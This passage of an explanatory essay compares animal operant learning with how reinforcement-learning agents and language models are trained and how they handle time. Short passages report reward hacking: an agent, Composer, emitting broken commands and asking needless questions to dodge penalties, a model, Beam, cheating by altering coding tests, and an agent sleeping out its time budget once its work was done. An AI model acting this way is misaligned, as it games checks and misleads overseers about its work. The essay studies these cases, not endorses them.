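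Developers often try to restore the lost signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies, including DAPO, which replaces equal-reward groups with new samples, and RL-ZVP, which assigns advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token (a word or part of a word), even when all the rewards are equal. How a machine responds to overtraining therefore depends partly on such choices, which the reward schedule does not determine.

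### Brains also change their parameters

Animals also learn by changing physical parameters, the strengths of their synapses, so one could object that the contrast between a gradient update and animal learning is superficial. Some models of the brain even use the same covariance. *Choice-correlated activity fluctuations underlie learning of neuronal category representation* describes a rule in which a synapse's expected change is proportional to the covariance between reward and neural activity, so the synapse strengthens if activity tends to be higher on well-rewarded trials.

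*Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* notes that theorists have proposed covariance-based synaptic rules as a basis for operant conditioning, the kind of learning that lever-pressing experiments study. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* offers some support from fruit flies. It examines operant matching, in which an animal divides its choices between two options in proportion to the rewards it gets from each, and draws on Loewenstein and Seung's proof that such rules lead to matching.

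The objection refutes any claim that only machines learn from covariance, but it gives less support to the analogy between schedules and dispositions. If brains and training programs both use covariance to change their parameters, a flat schedule should slow that part of learning in both. Explaining why interval-trained rats keep pressing for devalued food requires another mechanism, and the analogy holds only if the machine has it too.

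### Habits from repetition alone

Repetition is a strong candidate for the further mechanism. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) model habits as actions that grow stronger because the animal has recently taken them, whatever the outcome. This differs from the usual treatment of habit as model-free learning, which depends on past rewards.

In a common form of the rule, every action in a situation has a habit strength H between 0 and 1. After each choice, the strengths change by

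H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, an action that starts at 0.5 reaches about 0.83 after ten choices in a row. It reaches the same value whether those choices earned ten pellets or none.

A separate goal-directed system supplies the actions that the habit system copies. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* in which action A is initially rewarded half the time and action B is never rewarded. After 1,000 trials the probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time.

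Recent experiments support parts of this model. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a brain region the mice needed for the task. The signal accompanied movement and shrank as each sound came to predict the mouse's action. It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but did not respond significantly to rewards larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the action they had taken after a sound. In people, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that choosing an action more often during training increased habit strength at test. This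 kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

A rule based on repetition alone, though, would wrongly predict stronger habits under ratio schedules, because ratio-trained rats usually press faster and so repeat the action more often. Miller and colleagues report that their model reproduces the effects of schedules on habit formation, but it also includes a weight that shifts control between the two systems. A machine counterpart would need both a repetition rule and some way to shift control.

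Policy gradients are mathematically close to the habit rule. Many policies store a preference z for responding and convert it into a probability by θ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score with respect to z is then a − θ, the action taken minus its probability. The habit rule contains a difference of the same form, and Greenstreet and colleagues call the corresponding brain signal an action prediction error. The habit rule uses this difference by itself, whereas the policy gradient multiplies it by the return, usually minus a baseline.

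If every trajectory earns a return of 1 and the program subtracts no baseline, each update strengthens whatever the learner just did, as in the habit rule. These changes cancel on average when the learner samples its own actions. With θ = 0.8, for example, a response raises z by 0.2 and a wait lowers it by 0.8, but responses are four times as common. Chance can still shift the learner towards one action for a while. Subtracting the average return removes this effect too, because every trajectory then has an advantage of zero.

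In the habit model, the changes need not cancel, because another system chooses many of the actions. If the goal-directed system presses 90% of the time, the habit strength for pressing moves towards 0.9. Supervised training on recorded actions also makes those actions more probable without using their rewards, so a model trained to imitate a reward-trained agent could learn what that agent does without learning what the actions are for. Some gradient methods therefore strengthen actions by repetition, but an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline does not on average.

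In practice, language-model training does not always meet the conditions for exact cancellation. Han and Hu explain that the policy that generates the answers often differs slightly from the one being trained, because the two run on different software or the generating copy is out of date. Programs correct for this by reweighting the answers, and often cap the weights to limit noise. The weighted score may then no longer average zero, so without a baseline even a constant reward can move the parameters. The movement depends on the cap and on the mismatch between the two policies, so it need not favour frequent actions as a habit rule would. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* argues that synapses in the brain probably cannot subtract averages completely either, which would make them strengthen constantly.

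A learner driven by reward can also form habits if its actions are linked in a suitable network. In the model in *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, a standard reward-learning algorithm sets the links between behaviours. The simulated animal comes to pass through pressing on its way to other behaviours, and it continues to do so after the reward for pressing drops from 1 to 0. The habit comes from how the agent plans routes through its behaviours, and an ordinary policy gradient does not specify that planning.

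### Adaptation within an episode

A policy can change its behaviour during an episode without a parameter update if it can use information from earlier in the episode. A recurrent network has a memory of earlier steps, and a language model can use earlier text in its context window, the stretch of text available to it at once. In principle, such a policy could even track how its recent responses and rewards vary together, as a rat does according to rate-correlation theory.

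Whether training favours this depends on how much the task varies between episodes. Suppose half the food-box episodes use the interval schedule and half use a ratio schedule that rewards 40.1% of responses, with a penalty of 0.1 per response. Responding every second earns about 18 points a minute on the ratio schedule and loses 3 on the interval schedule, for an average of 7.5. A policy that identified the schedule and slowed to one response every ten seconds on the interval schedule would average 9.9, minus what it lost while identifying the schedule. That loss would be small, because ten quick responses would earn about four pellets on the ratio schedule and usually none or one on the interval schedule.

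The policy gradient would then tend to strengthen whatever computations let the agent use its reward history. If every episode used the same schedule, the agent would have no need to identify it and could do equally well with a fixed pattern of responding. An agent's flexibility could depend more on the mixture of schedules in training than on whether each one is a ratio or an interval schedule.

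The same reasoning applies to the value of the outcome. Suppose pellets add a point in some episodes and subtract a point in others, and the colour of a light shows which. Training on either schedule would favour a policy that responds only when the light shows that pellets add a point. Such a policy might pass a devaluation test that used the light, either by representing what the pellets are worth or by storing one rule for each colour. These two kinds of policy would behave differently only if the pellets lost their value in a way the agent had not encountered in training.

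## How training systems handle time: resets, parallel copies and replay

In the simplest training loop, one agent finishes an episode, the program updates the agent's parameters, and the next episode begins. Large training runs overlap these stages across thousands of machines because episodes of long tasks vary widely in duration.

### One batch of a language-model run

In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection describes training its language model, Beam, on mathematics, programming and other tasks, many of which require a long series of actions in a software environment. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one attempt in the batch had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest attempt each time would have left many machines idle.

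A batch begins with prompts, such as a bug report with a copy of the faulty program. The training system usually starts several copies of the model on each prompt. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate desktop and web software, the copies start from equivalent states and have the same budget. They diverge because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, so one copy may finish in five minutes and another in an hour.

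When a copy stops, another program scores its work. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this for coding tasks. The training system extracts the agent's code changes, applies them in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and runs the tests there. Once enough copies have finished, the system can compare their scores, as GRPO requires.

Meanwhile, the other machines keep working. The system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) immediately replaces each finished attempt with a new one. In *GLM-5* (2026), the system sends a batch to the training machines as soon as a set number of attempts have finished. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses only one attempt per prompt and builds each batch from whichever attempts finish next.

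The model also changes while attempts are still running. Reflection sent new parameters to the machines generating Beam's attempts after every training step, and unfinished attempts continued with the new parameters. One version of the model might therefore write the start of a solution and a later version the end. On average, the tokens were five versions old when the training program used them. Some systems limit how old tokens can be. The system in *K2-Horizon* (2026) drops an attempt if any of its tokens is more than five versions old.

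A model's parameters can thus change during an attempt, unlike those of the simple food-box learner. This makes the model a little more like a rat, whose behaviour changes within a session because of its own presses and pellets. But the model changes because of rewards that other copies earned in attempts that have already finished. It may act differently six hours into a task, before its own attempt has a score.

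Running many copies in parallel also gives the model far more experience than one copy could gather in the same time. Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If each had taken the median 12 minutes, they would add up to about 2,300 years.

### Delay counted in versions

Reflection measures the age of its training data in model versions, "not elapsed time". As *Laminar* (2025) explains, the number of versions that pass during an attempt depends on how long the attempt takes and how often the training program updates the model. An hour-long attempt ends six versions behind if updates come every ten minutes, and sixty behind if they come every minute.

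The experiments in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) show that allowing training on older data slows early progress. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that the highest learning rate at which training stays stable falls roughly in inverse proportion to the interval between synchronisations.

Longer attempts tend to fall further behind the current version of the model. In a case study in *DORA* (2026), responses that were one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for current ones. The older responses were also correct less often (55.6% compared with 58.9%), but this gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems took longer, so their answers were more likely to arrive after an update.

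A longer wait between press and pellet weakens a rat's learning, but delay alone does not change a policy gradient update, which is the same whether the result arrives after 12 minutes or six hours. Engineers could stop a run for a week and resume it from saved parameters, and the pause would leave no trace in the model. The data would even be fresher at first. Immediately after a restart, the measured difference between the version of Beam that generated the attempts and the version in training was about 60% smaller than usual. In Burke and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart.

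### Where seconds enter

Beam's reward includes a length penalty based on tokens, not seconds, so a 10,000-token solution gets the same penalty on a fast machine as on a slow one. Of two equally correct solutions, the shorter gets the higher reward. Each prompt comes with an effort setting that determines the model's budget. If the model exhausts the budget, the attempt ends without any reward for correctness.

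Seconds matter elsewhere in the system. Yan and colleagues describe the command timeout in this table, and Reflection describes the other two limits.

| Time limit | What happens when it expires | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of submitted code | The grader stops the code | The attempt scores 0 |
| Running time of an agent's command | The sandbox stops the command | Depends on what the agent does next |
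| Duration of the whole attempt | The training system discards the attempt | The attempt contributes nothing |

The time limit on submitted code penalises a slow program, however long the model took to write it. The limit on the whole attempt applies to the model's own speed. An attempt that exceeds this limit is discarded and earns neither reward nor penalty, so a fast correct solution gets credit while a slow correct one gets none. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that filtering by completion time can favour short responses for this reason.

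A deadline can therefore create time pressure that isn't in the reward rule. The pressure would also vary with the hardware, since an attempt that meets the deadline on a quiet server might miss it on a busy one. But Beam's records show no strong drift towards shorter responses. As long as the mix of tasks stayed the same, the median response length varied by at most a third, and by less than 5% in the later phases.

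Elapsed time can also matter in a sandbox, because background processes can keep working while the model produces its next action. Yan and colleagues' system preserves files and background processes between an agent's commands. In the runs they sampled, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action.

Suppose an agent starts compiling a program, which takes two minutes. If it checks after 30 seconds, it finds nothing. After two minutes, the compiled program is there and stays until the agent uses it. This has the timing of a fixed interval schedule, although the agent receives a useful result instead of a reward. The interval is fixed in seconds but not in steps. A model that generates 50 tokens a second produces 6,000 tokens in two minutes, while the same model on a busier server might produce 2,000. The agent can't learn a reliable waiting time by counting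 tokens, but it can run a command that pauses for two minutes or reads the clock.

Running copies in parallel doesn't change the schedule within each one. Sixteen copies of the simulated food box have separate supplies of pellets, so responding in one doesn't use up the pellets in another. The training system can collect up to 48 pellets a minute instead of three, but the feedback function within each copy still flattens in the same way. Copies would interfere with each other only if they shared a resource, such as a scoring service that accepted one submission an hour from the whole group.

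### Episodes that end and episodes that are cut off

Yan and colleagues note that the usual commands for restoring a code repository don't fully reset a software environment, because they leave other changes behind. Before reusing a grading sandbox, their system also checks installed packages, the time zone and running processes against a recorded baseline. If it can't restore them to the baseline, it deletes the sandbox.

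A reset also means deciding what the learner should assume about the rewards that would have come later. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a task they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode stops after a fixed number of steps, so the agent should jump on the last one.

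In a ten-step episode, jumping on step 10 gives a return of 1, jumping on step 9 gives 0, and jumping on step 1 gives −8. An agent that observes only "A" has the same information on every step. If it jumps with a probability of 10% on each step, its average return is about −2.8, so it does better by never jumping. An agent that also observes the remaining time can learn to jump on step 10. If the time limit never changes, counting steps from the start works just as well.

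Here the time limit is part of the task. In other tasks, the developer sets a limit only so that the agent practises from many starting points, and wants the agent to learn behaviour that would still work if the episode continued. The program then has to treat an episode cut off by the limit differently from one that ended on its own.

Suppose a simulated one-legged robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hopping forever is worth 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the last step before the limit is worth only 1, while the same posture early in a 300-step episode is worth about 95. The program therefore gets conflicting values for identical situations. Pardo and colleagues add the discounted estimated value of the final situation when time runs out, so the last step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100 again. If the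 robot falls, the program adds nothing, because the episode really has ended.

The two treatments produced different behaviour in Hopper, a standard simulation of a one-legged robot. When the time limit was part of the task and the agent could observe the time left, the robot threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When the program treated the limit as a cut-off, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. Its training episodes had lasted only about two seconds. (Pardo and colleagues give their length as 200 steps in the introduction and 300 in the description of the experiment.)

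So short episodes do not by themselves produce short-sighted behaviour. Delaying can still lower a learner's return if the learner counts discounted rewards beyond the cut-off.

Gymnasium now distinguishes a real ending, which Towers and colleagues call "termination", from a cut-off, which they call "truncation". The earlier OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate the two. By default, Gymnasium applies a time limit counted in steps. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, but if it truncates the episode, the agent should drive as though the race will continue.

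Only some interruptions in language-model training are real endings. Running out of tokens is a real ending for Beam, and the effort setting gives the model some information about its budget, much as Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time. Missing a deadline removes the attempt from training. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the system interrupts generation to install new parameters, but it gives no reward or penalty for the interruption and doesn't train on the unfinished work until that work meets the usual conditions. GRPO has no estimate of future reward to add at a cut-off, so Pardo and colleagues' solution doesn't directly apply to it.

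### Experience replay

Experience replay breaks up a learner's history further. After each action, the program stores the transition in a buffer, which might hold a million. Once the buffer is full, new transitions replace the oldest. For each update, the program draws a random sample, perhaps 256 transitions, and uses their prediction errors to adjust the learner's estimates. The sampled transitions stay in the buffer, so the program may draw them again.

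Random sampling from the replay buffer stabilises neural network training because consecutive updates no longer come from the same stretch of experience. It also helps the learner retain rare events, but it changes what the learner can find out about a schedule.

In the food box, the chance of a pellet rises with the time since the last response. Shuffling does little harm if each stored situation includes the number of steps since that response. A response one step after the last still produces a pellet 5% of the time, and a response after ten steps still produces one 40% of the time, whatever order the program replays them in.

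If the situation doesn't include that number, all responses look alike. Suppose half the stored responses came after one step and half after ten. About 23% of the responses in the buffer are then rewarded. The situation also looks the same before and after a response, so the stored transitions don't record that the response emptied the box. They are indistinguishable from those of a random ratio schedule that rewards 23% of responses.

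The program loses this information because it cuts experience into single transitions. If it stored whole sequences instead, a learner with memory could tell how many steps had passed since the last reward. The language-model systems above keep the order of events within each attempt. To preserve elapsed time as well, a program would have to store how long each step took.

Old transitions can also distort learning. If the food-box agent now responds on every step, only 5% of its responses are rewarded, but a large buffer may still contain many rewarded responses from when it paused more often. Pardo and colleagues found a related problem in a simple maze with a limit of 200 steps. As the agent improved, it reached the limit less often, so the stored cut-offs no longer reflected its current behaviour. Larger buffers made learning much worse when the program treated these cut-offs as real endings,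 but buffer size made almost no difference when it handled them correctly.

Rate-correlation theory is particularly hard to apply to replay of single transitions, because a shuffled buffer has no successive periods in which to count responses and rewards. Unless the stored states include recent counts of both, the learner experiences no correlation between response rate and reward rate that could make it goal-directed.

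Rats also replay experience. While a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, can repeat their activity patterns from an earlier run through a maze. This replay often preserves the order of events, forwards or backwards, so it resembles training on stored sequences more than training on shuffled transitions. The time between rewards also keeps passing for the rat during replay.

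### Robots that learn in real time

A physical robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that learned to walk from its own experience in about an hour. Its reward was the distance it moved in a set direction. When it left a circle of 30-centimetre radius, the direction switched to point back inside, so nobody had to return it to a starting position. The researchers ran five 80-minute trials with each of two learning algorithms.

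The first algorithm, SARSA(λ), learned from each experience as it arrived and did not store it, an approach known as streaming. To connect a reward with earlier actions, it kept a fading record of the robot's recent actions, called an eligibility trace. With Lupu and colleagues' settings, each entry in the trace lost half its strength after about 18 decisions, or about nine seconds, because the robot made a decision every half second. How close an action was to the reward in real time therefore affected how much credit it received, as contiguity may do in rats.

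The second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, used experience replay. It made a decision every 0.12 seconds, or about 40,000 per trial, and its buffer could hold a million transitions, so in the last minute of a trial it could still train on experience from the first. A robot that acts in real time can therefore learn from shuffled experience, and developers can choose separately whether to use resets and whether to use replay.

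Training ran in real time, but the researchers paused it to untangle the robot's cables and once to repair a leg. The reward grew with the distance covered, which makes it ratio-like, but the researchers measured only how well the robot walked. They did not test an interval-like reward for comparison or run a devaluation test.

### Learning from live users

Some language models also learn from their users. Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, says it turns users' interactions with its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. An online course by Daily Dose of DS dates the announcement to March 2026. For Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

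Time passes for these users whether or not the model acts, and the company can't reset them. Someone who has just rejected a suggestion may need a few moments before another is useful, which would resemble an interval schedule. But the model's training history is still a collection of separate interactions, because each version serves many people at once and what it learns from them takes effect only when the company releases the next version.

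Cursor reports that a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, while users accepted 28% more of those it made. If the second figure is a relative increase in the acceptance rate and the number of opportunities didn't change, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model would then have responded less for almost the same reward, as rats do on interval schedules. But it may have learned only which pieces of code were worth a suggestion, and nothing about when to pause. The two percentages fit either explanation, and they don't show whether the model would stop making suggestions if users' acceptance lost its value.

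Training records can also show a model exploiting its reward. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer learned to produce broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Such cases show what training reinforced, but not whether the agent acts out of habit or in pursuit of an outcome.

Reflection's run included a change that comes closer to devaluation. A separate model checked whether Beam had passed coding tests by cheating, for example by altering the tests. If Beam had cheated, the attempt lost its reward for correctness. Reflection updated the checking rules as Beam found new ways to cheat, so some actions that had earned rewards stopped earning them. A later fall in cheating would not show that Beam was goal-directed, because continued training could also have weakened a habit. To test devaluation properly, Reflection would have had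 to freeze Beam's parameters and tell it that the cheat no longer counted.

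## Experiments on machine agents under step limits and clock limits

If a trained agent succeeds at a task with a limit on the number of turns but fails at the same task with a limit in seconds, it has the skills for the task and the failure has something to do with time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports this comparison for language models that negotiated with each other.

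### Negotiating by turns and by the clock

One copy of a model played a hiring manager and another played a job candidate. They negotiated seven terms, including salary, location and vacation days. Each agent had a private table of points for the possible terms, and some trades benefited both sides. An agent could accept the latest proposal, make a new one, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

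The main experiment used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each message used up time as if the agent were speaking at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this rule. Agents could still miss a deadline after Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, so the clock seems to have counted computing time too. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each entry in this table.

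| Time limit | Deals when agents learned the limit once | Deals when each turn showed the seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| 300 seconds | 1 | 33 |
| 360 seconds | 11 | 56 |
| Total | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

With limits of five to nine turns instead, the same model closed 98–100% of deals at every limit. The few failed negotiations ended when one side chose to walk away.

Agents under the clock did not simply have too few turns. Agents told the time limit only at the start exchanged 6.7 messages on average, whereas five turns were enough for a deal 99% of the time under a turn limit. The countdown mainly made agents more willing to accept offers and had little effect on how good their own offers were. For offers of equal value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were about six times as high with the countdown.

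An agent can count turns from the transcript, but the transcript in the first condition contained no times. To estimate the time left, the agent had to count the words so far, divide by 2.5 words a second and allow for computing time it could not observe. An average message had 93 words and took 37 seconds to "speak". Six of them used about 223 seconds of the 240-second limit, so an agent that waited for a seventh had probably waited too long.

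Under the turn limits, a long message also used up no more of the limit than a short one, and each agent was told exactly which turn was the last. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a diagnostic contrast, not a matched experiment, and the gap between 4% and 99% does not measure the effect of having to estimate time.

One follow-up replaced the countdown with the same reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. Agents closed even more deals with this reminder than with the countdown, although it carried no information about elapsed time. They must therefore have failed originally in part because they did not make or accept concessions under pressure. The result also shows that closing deals before a deadline is an imperfect measure of sensitivity to time, because an agent that hurries from the start can succeed without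 tracking time.

Two further follow-ups tested whether agents had forgotten the limit or had not tried to estimate the time. One repeated the original limit every turn, and the other instructed agents to calculate the remaining time from the word count before acting. The table shows the change in the share of deals closed, in percentage points, compared with stating the limit once. Each comparison used 300 negotiations per condition.

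| Model | Repeating the limit | Calculating the time left | Showing the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +27 to +28 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21 to +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 to +19 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could evidently make a useful estimate when instructed to, but did not reliably do so on its own. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini, and it made performance much worse when there was no speaking delay. In that condition, at 240 seconds, GPT-5-mini closed 21% of deals with the instruction and 98% without it.

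The benefit of the countdown also depended on the model and the difficulty of the task. It was statistically significant in five of ten model configurations. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed about 31% of deals with or without the countdown. In a harder negotiation, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed at most 5% of deals under any clock. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay from the original task, the countdown raised the share of deals from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, but made no difference at two minutes or more, when nearly every negotiation succeeded anyway.

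### When the environment stops waiting

Reasoning can use up the available time. In the negotiations, GPT-5 produced about 1,800 reasoning tokens before each message and sent only two or three messages before the deadline. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running the same tasks in an environment that waited for the model and in one that did not.

Their 50 tasks consist of 20 games and 30 simulated websites. In one, the agent steers a moving snake towards apples. In another, it has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The agent receives a screenshot at most once a second and replies with an action, such as a click, a key press or a wait. Three clocks determine what happens in the meantime:

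- Under the paused clock, the environment freezes while the model computes. After the action, it moves forward by one second.
- Under the wall clock, the environment keeps moving for as long as the model and its servers take to reply.
- Under the token clock, every 64 tokens the model generates move the environment forward by one second, however fast the servers are.

The paused clock measures time in steps, as most simulated training environments do. Under the token clock, an action that takes n tokens to generate arrives n/64 seconds late. A model that generates 320 tokens before steering the snake acts on a screenshot that is five seconds old and receives none of the screenshots in between.

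The prompts explained the clock in use, including the rate of 64 tokens a second. These are the shares of tasks that two of the models completed:

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

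At high effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of tasks under the paused clock, which stops the environment while the model responds. When the environment kept running, Claude Opus 5 completed 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24%. Some of this loss was due to slow servers rather than the models. The token clock removes server speed from the comparison, and under it Claude Opus 5 still completed fewer than half as many tasks as under the paused clock.

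More reasoning improved both models' results when it did not count against the limit, but worsened them when it used up the available time. There were only 50 tasks, so the smaller differences come from very few successes. The four-percentage-point difference between low and high effort under the wall clock, for example, is two tasks.

Task completion can also depend on how much clock time each token takes. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks when every 32 tokens took one second, 56% when every 128 tokens did, and 62% when tokens took no time. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 54% and 60% throughout, presumably because it generated few tokens before each action. An agent can therefore do well under a running clock because it generates few tokens, without adjusting its reasoning to the time available.

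Fast replies alone were not enough to complete most tasks either. OpenAI Decisions, which picks from a list of possible actions, replied in 1.1 seconds on average and completed about 9% of tasks under the wall-clock limit. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about four seconds to reply and completed 43%.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, itself one of the tested models, identify the main cause of 2,326 failures under the wall clock. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9% to missing a change in the environment. In one case of overlong reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept rechecking coordinates and spent 12.5 seconds on its first move in a board game that allowed ten seconds per move. The remaining failures either had other causes, such as faulty clicks, or were unfinished attempts with no more specific explanation.

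Twenty-seven people also tried the tasks, with five attempts at each. They succeeded in 72.0% of game attempts, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but in only 7.3% of website attempts, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, which helped in the games, but they may have needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules of the web tasks. Failing under a clock limit therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a poor sense of time.

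The choice of clock would also matter for an interval schedule. In the simulated food box, generating 640 tokens before a response would take ten seconds under the token clock and raise the chance of finding a pellet to about 40%, but would not affect that chance under the paused clock. An agent that reasons at length would therefore pause between responses under the token clock, as interval-trained rats do, even if it had learned nothing about the schedule.

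### Judging how much time has passed

Deciding when to repeat a search is much like responding on an interval schedule, because the longer ago an agent looked up a fact, the more likely a new search is to return something different. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take this into account.

Cheng and colleagues built 1,864 conversations around 76 scenarios, some about archives that hardly change and others about stock prices. Each conversation had three versions, identical except for the delay before the user's last question. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look the information up again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear verdicts and tested 18 models on them. They averaged each model's accuracy on cases that needed a new lookup with its accuracy on cases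 that did not, so guessing would score 50%.

The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models responded to the timestamps by searching more often, including when people thought a new search was unnecessary.

The models also searched more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. If so, they were using step time as a poor substitute for elapsed time, since ten messages might take two minutes or two days.

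Models also have trouble estimating their own running time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on each of 68 tasks. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but below the actual duration for two smaller open models. GPT-5 also had to say which of two tasks would take longer. It chose correctly in only 2 of 11 pairs where the task labelled harder finished sooner, so it seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty.

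Newer agents can do better when they have a clock, but access to one is not enough on its own. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them check the time. GPT-6 Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long.

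Even when Astra stopped on time, it had not always worked the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 49 of its on-time runs on tool-use tasks. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

The agents' estimates of how long completed runs had taken depended heavily on clues in the transcript, such as times in program logs. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with these clues and 5.4 without them. Having the time in the text also greatly improved performance in the negotiations.

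A model can learn to use such information more reliably. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, trained small additions to a language model on questions such as whether a stored result had expired. The prompt described the situation, and a separate input supplied the elapsed seconds. Accuracy was 93% with the correct time, 55% with no time and 33% when they shuffled the times between questions. A version trained to read the time from the prompt reached 99%. But the model had to be given the time, and it did poorly on a kind of question left out of its training.

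Cheng and colleagues also greatly improved several open models by training them on the annotators' choices. Models may ignore time because they trained in environments that paused until they acted, but the success of this later training does not show that. None of these experiments trained otherwise identical models with and without a running clock. Sehgal and colleagues list other possible causes, such as too little information about timing in the training text, or a tendency to give less weight to an early instruction as a conversation grows.

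### Learning how long to plan

Agents can also learn about time from rewards alone if the time they spend planning affects the task. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose how long to plan in versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that kept moving while the agents planned.

Each agent had three parts. A slow planner simulated possible futures and chose better moves when it ran more simulations. A fast policy chose moves almost instantly. A small network, called the gate, decided how long the planner would run, from one to four frames of the game, with 32 simulations per frame. If the gate chose four frames, the fast policy made the first three moves while the planner ran 128 simulations, and the planner's move took effect on the fourth frame, by which time a ghost might have moved closer.

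Muppidi and colleagues trained the gate with the same policy gradient method as the cooking agents and left the planner unchanged. They added no penalty for slowness. A long plan disadvantaged the agent only because the game continued while it planned and because later rewards were discounted by the number of frames that had passed.

They also tested two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the board stayed the same while the agent planned, but planning used up limited clock time. Once the clock ran out, the fast policy made all remaining moves. The table compares the gate with the best fixed planning time in each game. The board-game figures are average results against other versions of the agent, where 0.5 is an even score.

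| Game | Best fixed planning time | Learned planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate adjusted the amount of planning to the situation. In Pac-Man, it tended to react at once when a ghost was close and plan for longer when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it planned briefly on nearly empty boards and for longer on crowded ones. In the board games, it mostly chose the shortest plans when little time was left on the clock.

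All this training took place in simulation, with time counted in frames or in planning simulations. Muppidi and colleagues then ran the three moving games on one processor and the planner on another, so the game continued in real time. Without further training, the agents scored about as well at nine frames a second as they had in simulation. Training with counted steps instead of seconds can therefore produce useful sensitivity to time, if the environment advances while the agent plans and the steps later correspond closely to real durations.

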